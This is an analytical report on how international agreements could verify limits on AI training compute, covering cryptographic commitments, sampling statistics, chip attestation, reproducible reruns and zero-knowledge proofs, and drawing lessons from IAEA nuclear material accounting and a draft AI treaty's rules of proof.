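### From activity to evidence

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", partly so that developers could show that they had trained a model themselves. The developer saves the model's parameters at intervals during training, along with the data used between saves. A checker can start from one saved version, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud extended the idea to "proof of training data", which shows what data went into a model. Inspectors would also need to know that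 the saved versions came from the chips they were monitoring. Another 2023 proposal would have the chips' firmware save occasional snapshots of the parameters in memory.

Current designs mainly capture activity through reports from the chip itself or through a network tap that copies the data moving in and out of a group of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could report the amount of computation, the data and the training techniques used. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips would ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, but insecure chips might need replacing, while some kinds of tap could be added to existing chips.

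*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a tap-based system for two rival states. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The tap runs the traffic through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and sends inspectors only the fingerprints. There is no known practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. Each fingerprint therefore serves as a commitment, which prevents the operator from altering the data unnoticed but reveals nothing useful about it. The operator keeps the data and writes a list of what each part is supposed to be.

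Later, inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The operator has to feed the corresponding data into a sealed computing room inside its own data center. Computers there check that the data matches the fingerprints, rerun the declared computation and compare the result with the recorded one. The machine that does the heavy computation never receives the recorded result, so it cannot copy that result. If everything matches, inspectors learn only that the checks passed.

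The record is valuable because the operator commits to it before inspectors choose which entries to check. If inspectors chose first, the operator could forge only the entries they asked for. Instead, it has to make every entry convincing or gamble on which ones inspectors will pick.

The same method works inside a single computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a Merkle tree to commit to a trace of a model's intermediate steps. The tree hashes the entries in pairs, then pairs and hashes the results until one fingerprint remains. To open one entry out of a million, the operator reveals that entry and about 20 hashes. The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and opened only randomly chosen paths through the trace.

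### How many records to check

If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the records are false and 300 are checked at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Cankaya gives figures for other cases.

| Records checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false | Largest false share consistent with no catches, at 95% confidence |
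|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 0.10% |

Enforcing a legal limit on training takes more checks on a larger cluster, because the limit is a fixed amount of computation and therefore a smaller share of what the cluster can do. Cankaya points out that the number of checks does not grow with the size of the cluster, which is true if the parties care about the share of false records. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 0.3 percent of what 10,000 H100s can do in a year at 50 percent utilization, so inspectors would need about 950 checks to catch it with 95 percent probability. With 100,000 H100s, the same run is 0.03 percent of the total, and inspectors would need about 9,500 checks.

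Inspectors cannot wait a year when 10,000 H100s can finish the run in 28 hours. If they sample every day, hiding a run at full speed would require falsifying nearly all of a day's records, and a handful of checks would expose it. A run that used 1 percent of the cluster would take 116 days. Ten checks a day would have a 95 percent chance of catching it within a month, when it would be about a quarter finished.

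These figures assume that each record covers the same amount of computation. If the operator could put an entire training run into one record out of a million, 300 checks would find it 0.03 percent of the time. A treaty would have to cap the size of a record or make the chance of checking a record proportional to its size. The figures also assume that a check always exposes a false record. If a check exposes one only half the time, 300 checks catch a 1 percent violation 78 percent of the time.

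### Who could have forged it

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its own identity, state or activity. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key. The chip hashes the software it loads. An inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hash. The signature shows that whoever produced the statement had the secret key, and the random number shows that the statement is not a copy of an old one. If the hash matches that of software inspectors have approved, they have reason to believe the log that the software keeps.

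According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organization FAR.AI of a meeting on AI verification, hardware attestation requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer and in how they manage the signing keys. Anyone with a key can sign a false statement. Physical attacks on attestation hardware have succeeded, and a state has plenty of time to attempt them on chips in its own data centers unless inspectors guard the chips. FAR.AI concludes that attestations from inside an adversary's data center are probably not enough on their own when the adversary is a government.

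The weight of an attestation depends on who could have forged it and whom it helps. American companies design most advanced AI chips, so China might suspect that the US government could get the chips' signing keys and fake evidence of a violation. The United States might suspect that China had extracted a key from one of its own chips and was using it to fake records of compliance. If only the operator could have altered a log, an entry showing a prohibited run is close to an admission, while a year of entries showing innocent inference is much weaker evidence. The reverse is true if only the accuser could have altered the log.

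Cankaya proposes a system without any chip that both sides must trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics, and in Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Each side instead brings its own computers to the sealed room, and no result leaves until they agree. The operator also receives a copy of everything the tap transmits and recalculates the fingerprints to check whether the tap is leaking secrets. The only parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibers, which they can inspect under a microscope.

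Courts ask about chain of custody, meaning who held a piece of evidence between its collection and the hearing, because any of those people could have changed it. A commitment removes most of this concern for the data, since inspectors will detect an alteration even if the operator has held the data for a year. But a tap on the wrong cable, or a counterfeit tap, would produce valid fingerprints of misleading traffic. The custody record should therefore also cover who built each tap, who installed it and who has been near it since. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling and of everyone who enters the building, plus random inspections of the devices.

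### When an honest record does not match

An authentic record can fail a rerun even if the operator did exactly what it declared. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100 million from 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. On AI chips, the order depends on the type of chip, the software version, how the operator divides the model among chips and how many requests the chips process together. A tiny difference can change which word a language model picks, and the two replies then diverge.

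One response, used in proof of learning, is to accept results that are close enough, but a cheater can exploit the tolerance allowed for rounding errors. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to defeat partial reruns as an unsolved problem.

The other response is to record enough information to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two widely used inference programs give identical results when every relevant condition is the same, provided they avoid operations whose order depends on chance timing. Of those conditions, only the number of requests processed together changes during normal service, and the operator can log it. Cankaya also reproduced results bit for bit in software that imitated several types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors would not need identical hardware. Rounding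 errors then become useful evidence because they are characteristic of the hardware and software that produced them.

These tests covered individual setups and do not show how often honest records would fail across a working data center. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one commenter objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software breaks an exact rerun, and that any update can introduce one. After Cankaya replied that inference is normally reproducible, the commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training.

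Training is harder to check than inference, partly because each step depends on all the earlier ones. To rerun one stretch, inspectors need the run's complete state at the start of that stretch, which is roughly 1.4 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Suppose 10,000 chips train for 28 hours and save their state every hour. The saved states take up about 40 terabytes, but rerunning a single hour would take 100 similar chips more than four days. Saving every minute would shorten the rerun of one stretch to less than two hours but increase storage to about 2.4 petabytes. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

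### Proof without a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For inference, the statement is roughly "I have a model that matches this published fingerprint, and running it on this input gives this output." The operator attaches a proof file that anyone can check mathematically. If the proof system is sound, producing a valid file for a false statement is practically impossible, so inspectors can check the statement without access to the secret model.

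The obstacle has been the amount of computation these proofs require. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described such methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a much faster prototype, and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta.

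*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that proving inference took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A single H100 proved about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second. For a 1,024-token request, the proof was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reported that proving 1,000 tokens from this model took 14.3 hours before FlashProve.

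With an overhead of 72 times, proving every reply would be impractical, but proving a sample is feasible. At the reported speed, one H100 could prove 300 requests of that length in about 47 minutes, or about 9,300 in a day. If all 9,300 proofs were valid, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than about 0.03 percent of the committed replies were false. Checking those proofs on one ordinary processor would take almost two days, so inspectors would need a few processors to keep up with the H100.

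The mathematical guarantees depend on software that implements them correctly. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve exists in three versions (the paper, a formal specification and the running code) and that Anthropic does not promise that they match. The team used a computer proof system to verify a slow version of the checking program, and the fast version agreed with it on every test proof. Nobody has formally verified the program that generates the proofs. This matters more to the operator than to an accuser, because a faulty generator could leak secrets or make the proof of a true statement fail, but a correct checker should still reject false statements.

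FlashProve also proves inference, not training. FAR.AI describes early work by two research groups on extending zero-knowledge proofs to other properties, including the amount of computation used in training.

### Work that leaves no record

Suppose a state has 100,000 declared chips that pass every check, and trains a forbidden model on 10,000 hidden chips. The proofs are all still valid, because each one covers only a particular computation and doesn't rule out others. The declared chips would have passed whether or not the hidden ones existed, so the proofs have a likelihood ratio of one as evidence about hidden chips.

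Baker and colleagues' framework separates verifying declared work from showing that there is no undeclared work. The second task requires accounting for all the capacity of known data centers and ruling out hidden ones. In the online discussion, Cankaya agreed that tracking chips is a very important problem that the proposed system does not solve, and finding undeclared clusters is largely a job for intelligence agencies.

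Within a known data center, inspectors can look for work missing from the records by comparing the recorded computation with the chips' capacity and power draw. If the declared inference accounts for 99 percent of what the chips could have done, at most 1 percent remains for anything else. The estimate has to use the speed that the chips could reach, because an operator could declare inefficient inference and use the spare capacity for training.

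Inspectors can also test whether a machine is holding undeclared data by filling its memory with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces back within a deadline. If the machine has kept a hidden model in that space, it cannot return all the pieces in time. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and filling their storage drives would take hours. By one reading of first experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping a single rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. That is far too slow for frequent checks, and the untouched space could hide many models.

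Amodo is also studying whether taps can split the light in the fastest cables without disrupting them. This matters for training because chips exchange gradients over internal networks that carry far more data than the links to customers. A tap on the outside links of a few hundred chips can capture the inference they serve. To capture training, inspectors would need to monitor a perimeter as large as the whole training cluster or take random samples from the internal cables.

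### Whether the recorded work was forbidden

A successful rerun shows that a certain program ran, but someone still has to decide what the program was for. If the tap had covered the physics group's chips, inspectors could rerun part of the simulation in the sealed room. A match would be strong evidence that the chips ran the declared code. But code declared as a simulation could still have trained a model, so someone the accuser trusts would have to examine it, or the treaty would have to limit operators to approved programs.

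Some rules take less judgment to enforce than others. Inspectors can check whether a model is on an approved list by simply comparing fingerprints, and Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. Cankaya would also use AI systems to screen records for forbidden purposes, such as covert influence campaigns, and those systems would make mistakes. Checking a limit on training is closer to checking a list than to judging purpose, because inspectors who have the code can count operations once the treaty defines which ones to include.

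Commitments can also prevent a state from dividing a forbidden run into permitted parts. If every training record includes fingerprints of the starting and finished models, the starting fingerprint of a run that continues an earlier one will match the earlier run's final fingerprint. Inspectors can then count the two runs as one without seeing either model. An operator could break this link by slightly altering the model between runs. The rule should therefore require a record of every change to a model and treat a run that starts from a model with no recorded origin as a reporting breach in itself.

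### What a failed check proves

Checks in Cankaya's system can fail in three ways, and they are not equally strong evidence.

| Failure | Possible innocent cause | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The operator cannot produce data that fits the fingerprint | Lost or corrupted storage | Treat the check as failed; require backups and an explanation |
| The rerun gives a different result | Wrong settings in the log, faulty hardware, unpredictable software | Repeat the rerun with corrected settings and check neighboring records |
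| The two sides' computers disagree | A fault in either side's computer | Investigate the equipment before drawing any conclusion about the operator |

Cankaya treats only the first as an outright failure by the operator. It is reasonable for the operator to bear the burden of production in that case, since it knew it had to keep the data and could have stored several copies. However, a missing file does not prove training, and deliberate destruction raises separate questions.

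The argument for sampling is that it deters a state that wants to cheat in secret, because inspectors need to catch it only once. The commenter who had questioned exact reruns objected that this works only if a flag means cheating. If honest operators also set off flags, a cheater can keep its violations few enough that its flags look like the usual false alarms, which inspectors will have learned to ignore.

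Cankaya's draft partly addresses the danger. Exact reruns should make false alarms rare, and both sides would test the system in advance to learn what causes them. They would also agree on a series of steps that disclose progressively more and end by attributing a mismatch to error or malice. But the draft leaves the content of those steps open because it is partly a political matter, and the commenter replied that no procedure can attribute a mismatch more reliably than the detector's error rate allows.

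That answer is too pessimistic if the later steps bring in new evidence, such as a rerun on different hardware, whose errors are independent of the first step's. Counting failures also helps. Suppose 0.1 percent of honest records fail, and a violation makes another 1 percent fail. In 300 checks, a compliant operator has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure, so a single failure is weak evidence. In 1,000 checks, the chance of five or more failures is about 0.4 percent for a compliant operator and about 98 percent for a violator, which makes that result roughly 270 times as likely if there is a violation.

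A more careful cheater could falsify only 0.1 percent of its records, which would double the number of failures. Using that share of 10,000 H100s, it would take more than three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With 100,000 H100s it would take 116 days, so this kind of cheating is a bigger problem on the largest clusters. All these calculations require a known and stable rate of honest failures. A faulty software update could cause hundreds of failures at once, and an operator could run unreliable equipment on purpose to raise the normal rate. The treaty would need to cap the failure rate and treat exceeding the cap as a breach, whatever the cause.

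Inspectors should treat missing attestations similarly. Chips break, restart and lose their connections, so a few gaps are normal. Inspectors can limit what the gaps could conceal by adding up the missing time. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 H100-hours at 50 percent utilization. If 10 of 10,000 chips are not reporting at any time, the gaps add up to 240 chip-hours a day and would take more than three years to reach that total. If 1,000 chips stop reporting together, they could complete the run in less than 12 days. The treaty could set an allowance of missing chip-hours well below 278,000 and require the operator to let inspectors examine the nonreporting chips before the total reaches that limit.

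## Declarations that do not add up: nuclear material accounting

Tallying missing chip-hours is a form of accounting, and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with accounts that do not balance. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153; IAEA, 1972) is the model for safeguards agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them. At plants that process plutonium as powder or liquid, the accounts almost never balance exactly. Inspectors must work out whether the gap comes from measurement error, plutonium stuck in the machinery or diversion to a weapons program.

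### The balance and its error

About once a year, the operator of such a plant measures everything it holds. The IAEA defines "material unaccounted for", or MUF, as

MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory.

The part in parentheses is what the plant should hold according to its records, and the closing inventory is what the operator measured. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480, and the operator then measures 117, its MUF is 3 kilograms. In a store of sealed containers, MUF should be zero, because the operator only has to count them. In a plant that dissolves fuel, every term has a measurement error, so some MUF is normal, and it can be negative.

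All these figures come from the operator, so inspectors remeasure a sample. A state that takes plutonium can keep accurate records and hope the loss looks like measurement error, or it can falsify the records so that they balance. If it falsifies them, some containers will hold less than the labelled amount, and inspectors can find them. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. To get 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity, the state would have to empty at least four. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to measure 438 containers for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the four, or 160 for a 50 percent chance.

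### The smallest loss that accounting can detect

If the state does not falsify its records, detection depends on the size of the measurement error. The usual rule is to raise an alarm when material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeds two to three standard deviations of its measurement error (Burr, Bonner and colleagues, *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*). The IAEA's outside advisers recommended a goal of at least a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms in less than 5 percent of cases (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, 2014).

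These goals determine the smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 5 percent false alarm rate puts the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard deviations. For a real loss to exceed the threshold 95 percent of the time, it has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the resulting formula:

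smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput between inventories.

The IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent at plutonium reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Johnson (2009), in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, applied this figure to Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tons of fuel a year containing about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. One percent of that plutonium is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The smallest detectable loss under the formula is about 263 kilograms. The table shows how an annual balance with that error would respond to smaller losses.

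| Plutonium taken in a year | Chance of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – |
| 8 kg | 6% | 1.2 |
| 80 kg | 26% | 5 |
| 160 kg | 64% | 13 |
| 263 kg | 95% | 19 |

An alarm, or the absence of one, is almost worthless as evidence of whether one significant quantity has been diverted. Kuperman and colleagues report that the IAEA responded by adopting a weaker goal that its measurements could meet. Lyman found no sign that the agency still used that goal after 1991.

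More frequent balances would help, because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. Rokkasho would process about 154 kilograms in a week, and with a 1 percent measurement error, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kilograms, ignoring errors in measuring what is still in the pipes. But a full inventory takes about a week. Operators can instead estimate the plutonium as it moves through the plant, but Kuperman and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 6 percent for one such system at Rokkasho.

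Weekly balances are also less effective against slow diversion. If each week's error is independent, the errors partly cancel over a year, and the smallest detectable loss is about 36 kilograms. If the instruments are always off by the same 1 percent, the errors add up, and the smallest detectable loss is still 263 kilograms. More frequent balances do not remove this kind of error, just as more seismic readings could not remove a wrong bias correction.

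A leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant accidentally tested its near-real-time accounting, which the operator and European inspectors had described as "fully operational" in 2001. About 190 kilograms of dissolved plutonium escaped from a broken pipe inside the plant. The accounting staff noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to confirm the cause. The accounts revealed the loss before the plant's safety detectors did, but by then it exceeded 20 significant quantities.

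### Seventy kilograms in the glove boxes

Japan's fuel plant at Tokai, which opened in 1988, mixed plutonium and uranium powder inside 17 sealed chambers called glove boxes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, the designers expected about 1.5 kilograms of material to stick in each box. Engineers and IAEA inspectors noticed a larger buildup soon after the plant opened. It reached about 20 kilograms by 1990 and about 70 by 1994. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that three of the boxes together held 43 kilograms.

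The operator had an instrument for measuring plutonium inside the boxes, but the overall uncertainty was about 15 percent, or about 10 kilograms out of 69, the more exact figure for the MUF. Even if nearly all the missing plutonium was in the boxes, the IAEA could not rule out with 95 percent confidence that someone had taken a significant quantity. The agency asked the operator to cut the boxes open and measure the plutonium directly, but the operator resisted.

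In May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the dispute public. The operator then agreed to shut the plant and recover the plutonium. In November 1996, eight years after the buildup began, the operator announced that it had spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment and that the MUF was below 10 kilograms, though still above one significant quantity. Work on the old equipment took longer. *Dismantling of Gloveboxes for MOX Fuel Fabrication by a Glovebox Dismantling Facility* (Uematsu, Kashiro and Tobita, 2002) reports that workers dismantled eight glove boxes between 1996 and 2000, and that each took 50 to 100 working days.

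Recovering the plutonium was much stronger evidence than another measurement through the walls of the boxes would have been. The operator had said where the plutonium was and roughly how much there was, so its explanation would have been wrong if the boxes had been nearly empty. Estimates of such residues can be far off even when nobody has diverted anything. When a similar French plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kilograms of plutonium in the glove boxes. By 2009 the cleanup had recovered 22 kilograms, and French officials thought the total might reach 39.

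### The missing 206 kilograms

The larger Japanese discrepancy was at the Tokai reprocessing plant. *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (The Japan Times, January 2003) reported the government's figure of 206 kg for the total shortfall since the plant opened in 1977, nearly 3 percent of the plutonium that should have been in the fuel. The expected amount was an estimate of what reactors had produced, so an overestimate would create a shortfall even if the plant had lost nothing.

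In April the government reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives the breakdown: 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste, 29 had decayed, and 12 had probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes. The ministry said the IAEA had endorsed these findings.

The IAEA's glossary warns that a state can use entries for waste, discards and radioactive decay to conceal a diversion if inspectors do not verify them. Japan explained its shortfall with the same kinds of entries, so the value of the explanation depended on independent checks. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency and Japan agreed in 1996 to check the liquid waste by random sampling, and that by 1998 the results differed from the operator's declarations. The operator later improved its methods. Lyman still doubted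 that anyone could know the revised amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste and fuel tubes is hard to measure.

Whether the remaining 59 kilograms is suspicious depends on the type of error. A constant 1 percent bias over the plant's lifetime would produce a gap of about 71 kilograms, so 59 would be unremarkable. If the errors were 1 percent each year and independent, they would partly cancel over 26 years, leaving a standard deviation of only about 14 kilograms, and 59 would be more than four standard deviations from zero. Since the first estimate came from reactor calculations, a lasting bias is plausible, but the balance alone cannot rule out a diversion of several significant quantities.

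The IAEA did not find a violation in either case. A gap in the accounts is not itself a breach, and physical evidence supported both explanations. In 2003 the agency said it remained confident that nobody had diverted material from the reprocessing plant. It based that judgment on cameras, seals and Japan's cooperation as well as the balance.

### "Not able to verify"

Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents the agency's member states, can act without deciding that a diversion took place. It need only find that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The Board may then report the matter to the UN Security Council and, in some circumstances, cut off assistance to the state or suspend its membership privileges. Before acting, it must consider how much assurance the inspections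 have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

The provision covers cases in which a monitor can neither certify compliance nor find a violation. The Board can act while admitting that it does not know whether a state has complied. It does not have to treat unproven compliance as cheating, the way US officials did with Soviet nuclear tests.

If applied strictly, paragraph 19 would cover innocent states too. Accounting can never show with high confidence that a plant as large as Rokkasho has not lost 8 kilograms, so the Board could act against any state with such a plant. The Board does not have to, because the paragraph says only that it "may" act, but using that discretion exposes it to accusations of favoritism.

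North Korea made that accusation in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994* (1994), complaining that the agency pursued a tiny amount of North Korean plutonium while defending Japan's 70 kilograms. The Board had made a paragraph 19 finding against North Korea in April 1993. Inspectors could check Japan's explanation by opening the glove boxes, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) reports that IAEA investigations had shown North Korea to be hiding information about its past production. The complaint would be fair only if the size of the gap were the test.

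The Board can also find that a state has failed to comply with its agreement. *Diversion and non compliance* (2022) notes that differences in wording among the IAEA's documents have led to debate about what the rules on non-compliance mean. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material was non-compliance, and separately that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. Neither finding required proof that Iran had used the material in a weapon.

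A state bears a burden of production well before the Board considers such a finding, because it has to explain its accounts. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, with more access than a routine one, if it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. The Additional Protocol, an agreement the IAEA introduced in 1997, requires states that choose to adopt it to clarify their declarations on request. The agency can ask for access to resolve a question or inconsistency, but it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond.

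South Africa took on much more than that minimum. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then declared its nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA had to judge whether the declaration was complete. No inspector had monitored the enrichment plant while it was producing the uranium. South Africa gave inspectors access to sites beyond those it had declared and to the plant's operating records, which they used to estimate how much the plant could have made.

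President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's weapons program in March 1993, and inspectors could then examine its records and facilities as well. Later that year the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. The old operating records were valuable partly because staff had written them before the country expected inspections, and years of consistent entries would have been hard to forge afterward. Inspectors could still reconstruct production only approximately, so their finding did not prove that South Africa had declared every kilogram. South Africa had also given up its weapons and had much to gain from openness, whereas a state with a current military program to protect would risk far more by being as open.

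### Accounts of chip-hours

A training treaty would need one account for chips and another for what they did. Chips are countable, so the first should balance exactly: the opening count, plus deliveries, minus removals, should equal the closing count. The second account could be

unaccounted chip-hours = chips × hours − (training + inference + other work + idle time + failed jobs).

Ten thousand H100s provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the account has an error of 1 percent, the smallest reliably detectable diversion is about 2.9 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours, so an operator could hide several such runs within the error. Detecting one run with 95 percent probability and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would require an annual error below 0.1 percent.

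Operators can close this account every day because they can count chip-hours without stopping the chips. A hidden run using 1 percent of the cluster would take 2,400 chip-hours a day, which is one standard deviation if the daily error is 1 percent. If the errors are independent from day to day, 11 days of accounts would be enough to detect the run with 95 percent probability, long before it finished on day 116. The method would fail if the errors had a constant bias.

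An operator could easily bias the account by recording every missing hour as idle time, so that the account always balanced. Inspectors would therefore need their own power measurements to establish how long the chips were idle. If chips are idle 20 percent of the time and inspectors can measure that idle time to within 5 percent of its value, idle time alone adds an error of 1 percent of the site's total capacity.

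Failed jobs are harder to check because the chips really were computing, and a training run that supposedly crashed may have saved a usable model just beforehand. The treaty could require operators to save their progress regularly and account for all work up to the last save as ordinary training. With hourly saves, an operator could attribute the loss of at most 10,000 chip-hours to a crash on all 10,000 chips. Twenty-eight such crashes would still add up to enough computing for a prohibited run, but saving every ten minutes would raise the number of crashes needed to 167.

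Inspectors can still measure plutonium stuck in a glove box years later, but a used chip-hour leaves only records. An explanation for a discrepancy in chip-hours is therefore useful only if it predicts something that inspectors can reproduce or find in records from the time.

| Explanation for a gap | What should be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were idle | Those chips drew little power | Compare the inspectors' own power readings |
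| A job crashed | There is an error log and a saved state from just before the crash | Rerun the job from the last save |
| A physics group borrowed the chips | The group has job records, code and output | Rerun part of the simulation |
| The measurements were wrong | The gap fits the known error of the instruments | Recalibrate them and recalculate the total |

If the errors are random, some days should show more recorded work than the chips could have done. Months of gaps in the same direction would point to a measurement bias or a diversion, and recalibration could help distinguish them. The operator would also have to respond within hours or days, whereas the Tokai fuel plant took two and a half years.

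Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that states rarely request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Unbalanced chip-hour accounts could be such a trigger, but the threshold would have to be strict. With daily accounts at 500 data centers, a 5 percent false alarm rate would trigger about 25 unnecessary inspections a day. A threshold of three standard deviations would reduce that to about two every three days, but would make the smallest detectable diversion about 40 percent larger.

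## Who must prove what in draft AI agreements

A treaty's rules of proof determine whether a gap in the accounts leads to an inspection, a shutdown or nothing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the most detailed text available, spreads these rules over several articles. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body runs the monitoring, and either council member can veto the body's decisions.

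| Step | Evidence required | Who decides | Who loses if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP (Article IV) | Code, data and an estimate of the computation | US and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | The operator |
| Switching off chips (Article VII) | Lack of "sufficient assurance" that the use is permitted | The technical body, subject to veto | The operator |
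| Challenge inspection (Article X) | "Credible information" | The council, by consensus | The state that wants the inspection |
| Finding of a violation (Article XI) | Not specified | The council, by consensus | The accuser |
| Protective action, including force (Article XII) | "Credible evidence" | The state that acts, with a council review afterward | The target |

The draft has no general rule on the burden of proof, so the last column is an inference from how each article works.

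### A presumption about aims

Article II defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No power reading or log could prove that an operator was trying to build one. The article therefore provides that unauthorized development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

With a limit on the size of training runs, the accuser doesn't have to prove intent, but must still prove that the run took place and exceeded the limit. Not having to prove intent matters most under Article XII, which permits action against activities "aimed at" superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, and they want to stop people from building it by accident. If they are right, the size of a run is a better guide to the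 danger than the operator's plans.

Suppose a group of hospitals trains an oversized diagnostic model without authorization. The technical body could have authorized the run under Article IV's exceptions for medical technology, but because it didn't, the presumption applies. The draft does not specify whether the hospitals could rebut the presumption by opening their code and data. If they could, the presumption would only shift the burden of proof on one point. Otherwise, training without a permit would count as an attempt to build something able to destroy humanity.

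The limit is lower for models that existed before the agreement, which may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of additional training. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, could do that much training in about ten weeks. The presumption could therefore apply to people whose chips were not monitored.

The presumption covers only breaches of the training limits, so it does not apply to an undeclared cluster, which breaches Article V. An accuser who has found the cluster but can't show what its chips computed would still have to prove the aim some other way before Article XII applied.

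The draft also resolves one technical question, how to count FLOP, against the operator. It uses the higher of equivalent 16-bit operations and total operations in the format used, so an operator can't reduce its count by choosing a different number format.

### Switching off chips that nobody can check

Under Article VII, an operator must power off its hardware if the technical body judges that current methods cannot provide "sufficient assurance" that the hardware is not doing prohibited work, even if nobody has accused the operator of anything. Inspectors or instruments must then keep confirming that the hardware is off. The IAEA can similarly act when it is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, but its Board may decide to do nothing, while the Article VII shutdown is mandatory.

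The draft gives no figure for "sufficient assurance", so whether a data center can keep running after an alarm may depend on how the technical body interprets the term. Suppose the body requires 99 percent confidence in compliance. With a base rate of 1 violation in 1,000, the data center that lent its chips to the physics group would pass before the alarm. The alarm raises the probability of a violation to about 9 percent, so the data center would then fail, and 10,000 H100s worth roughly $300 million at the draft's 2025 prices would stand idle until the operator explained the simulation. If the body required only 90 percent confidence, the chips could keep running. The rule sounds stricter in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, where a facility must shut down if its chips cannot be verified.

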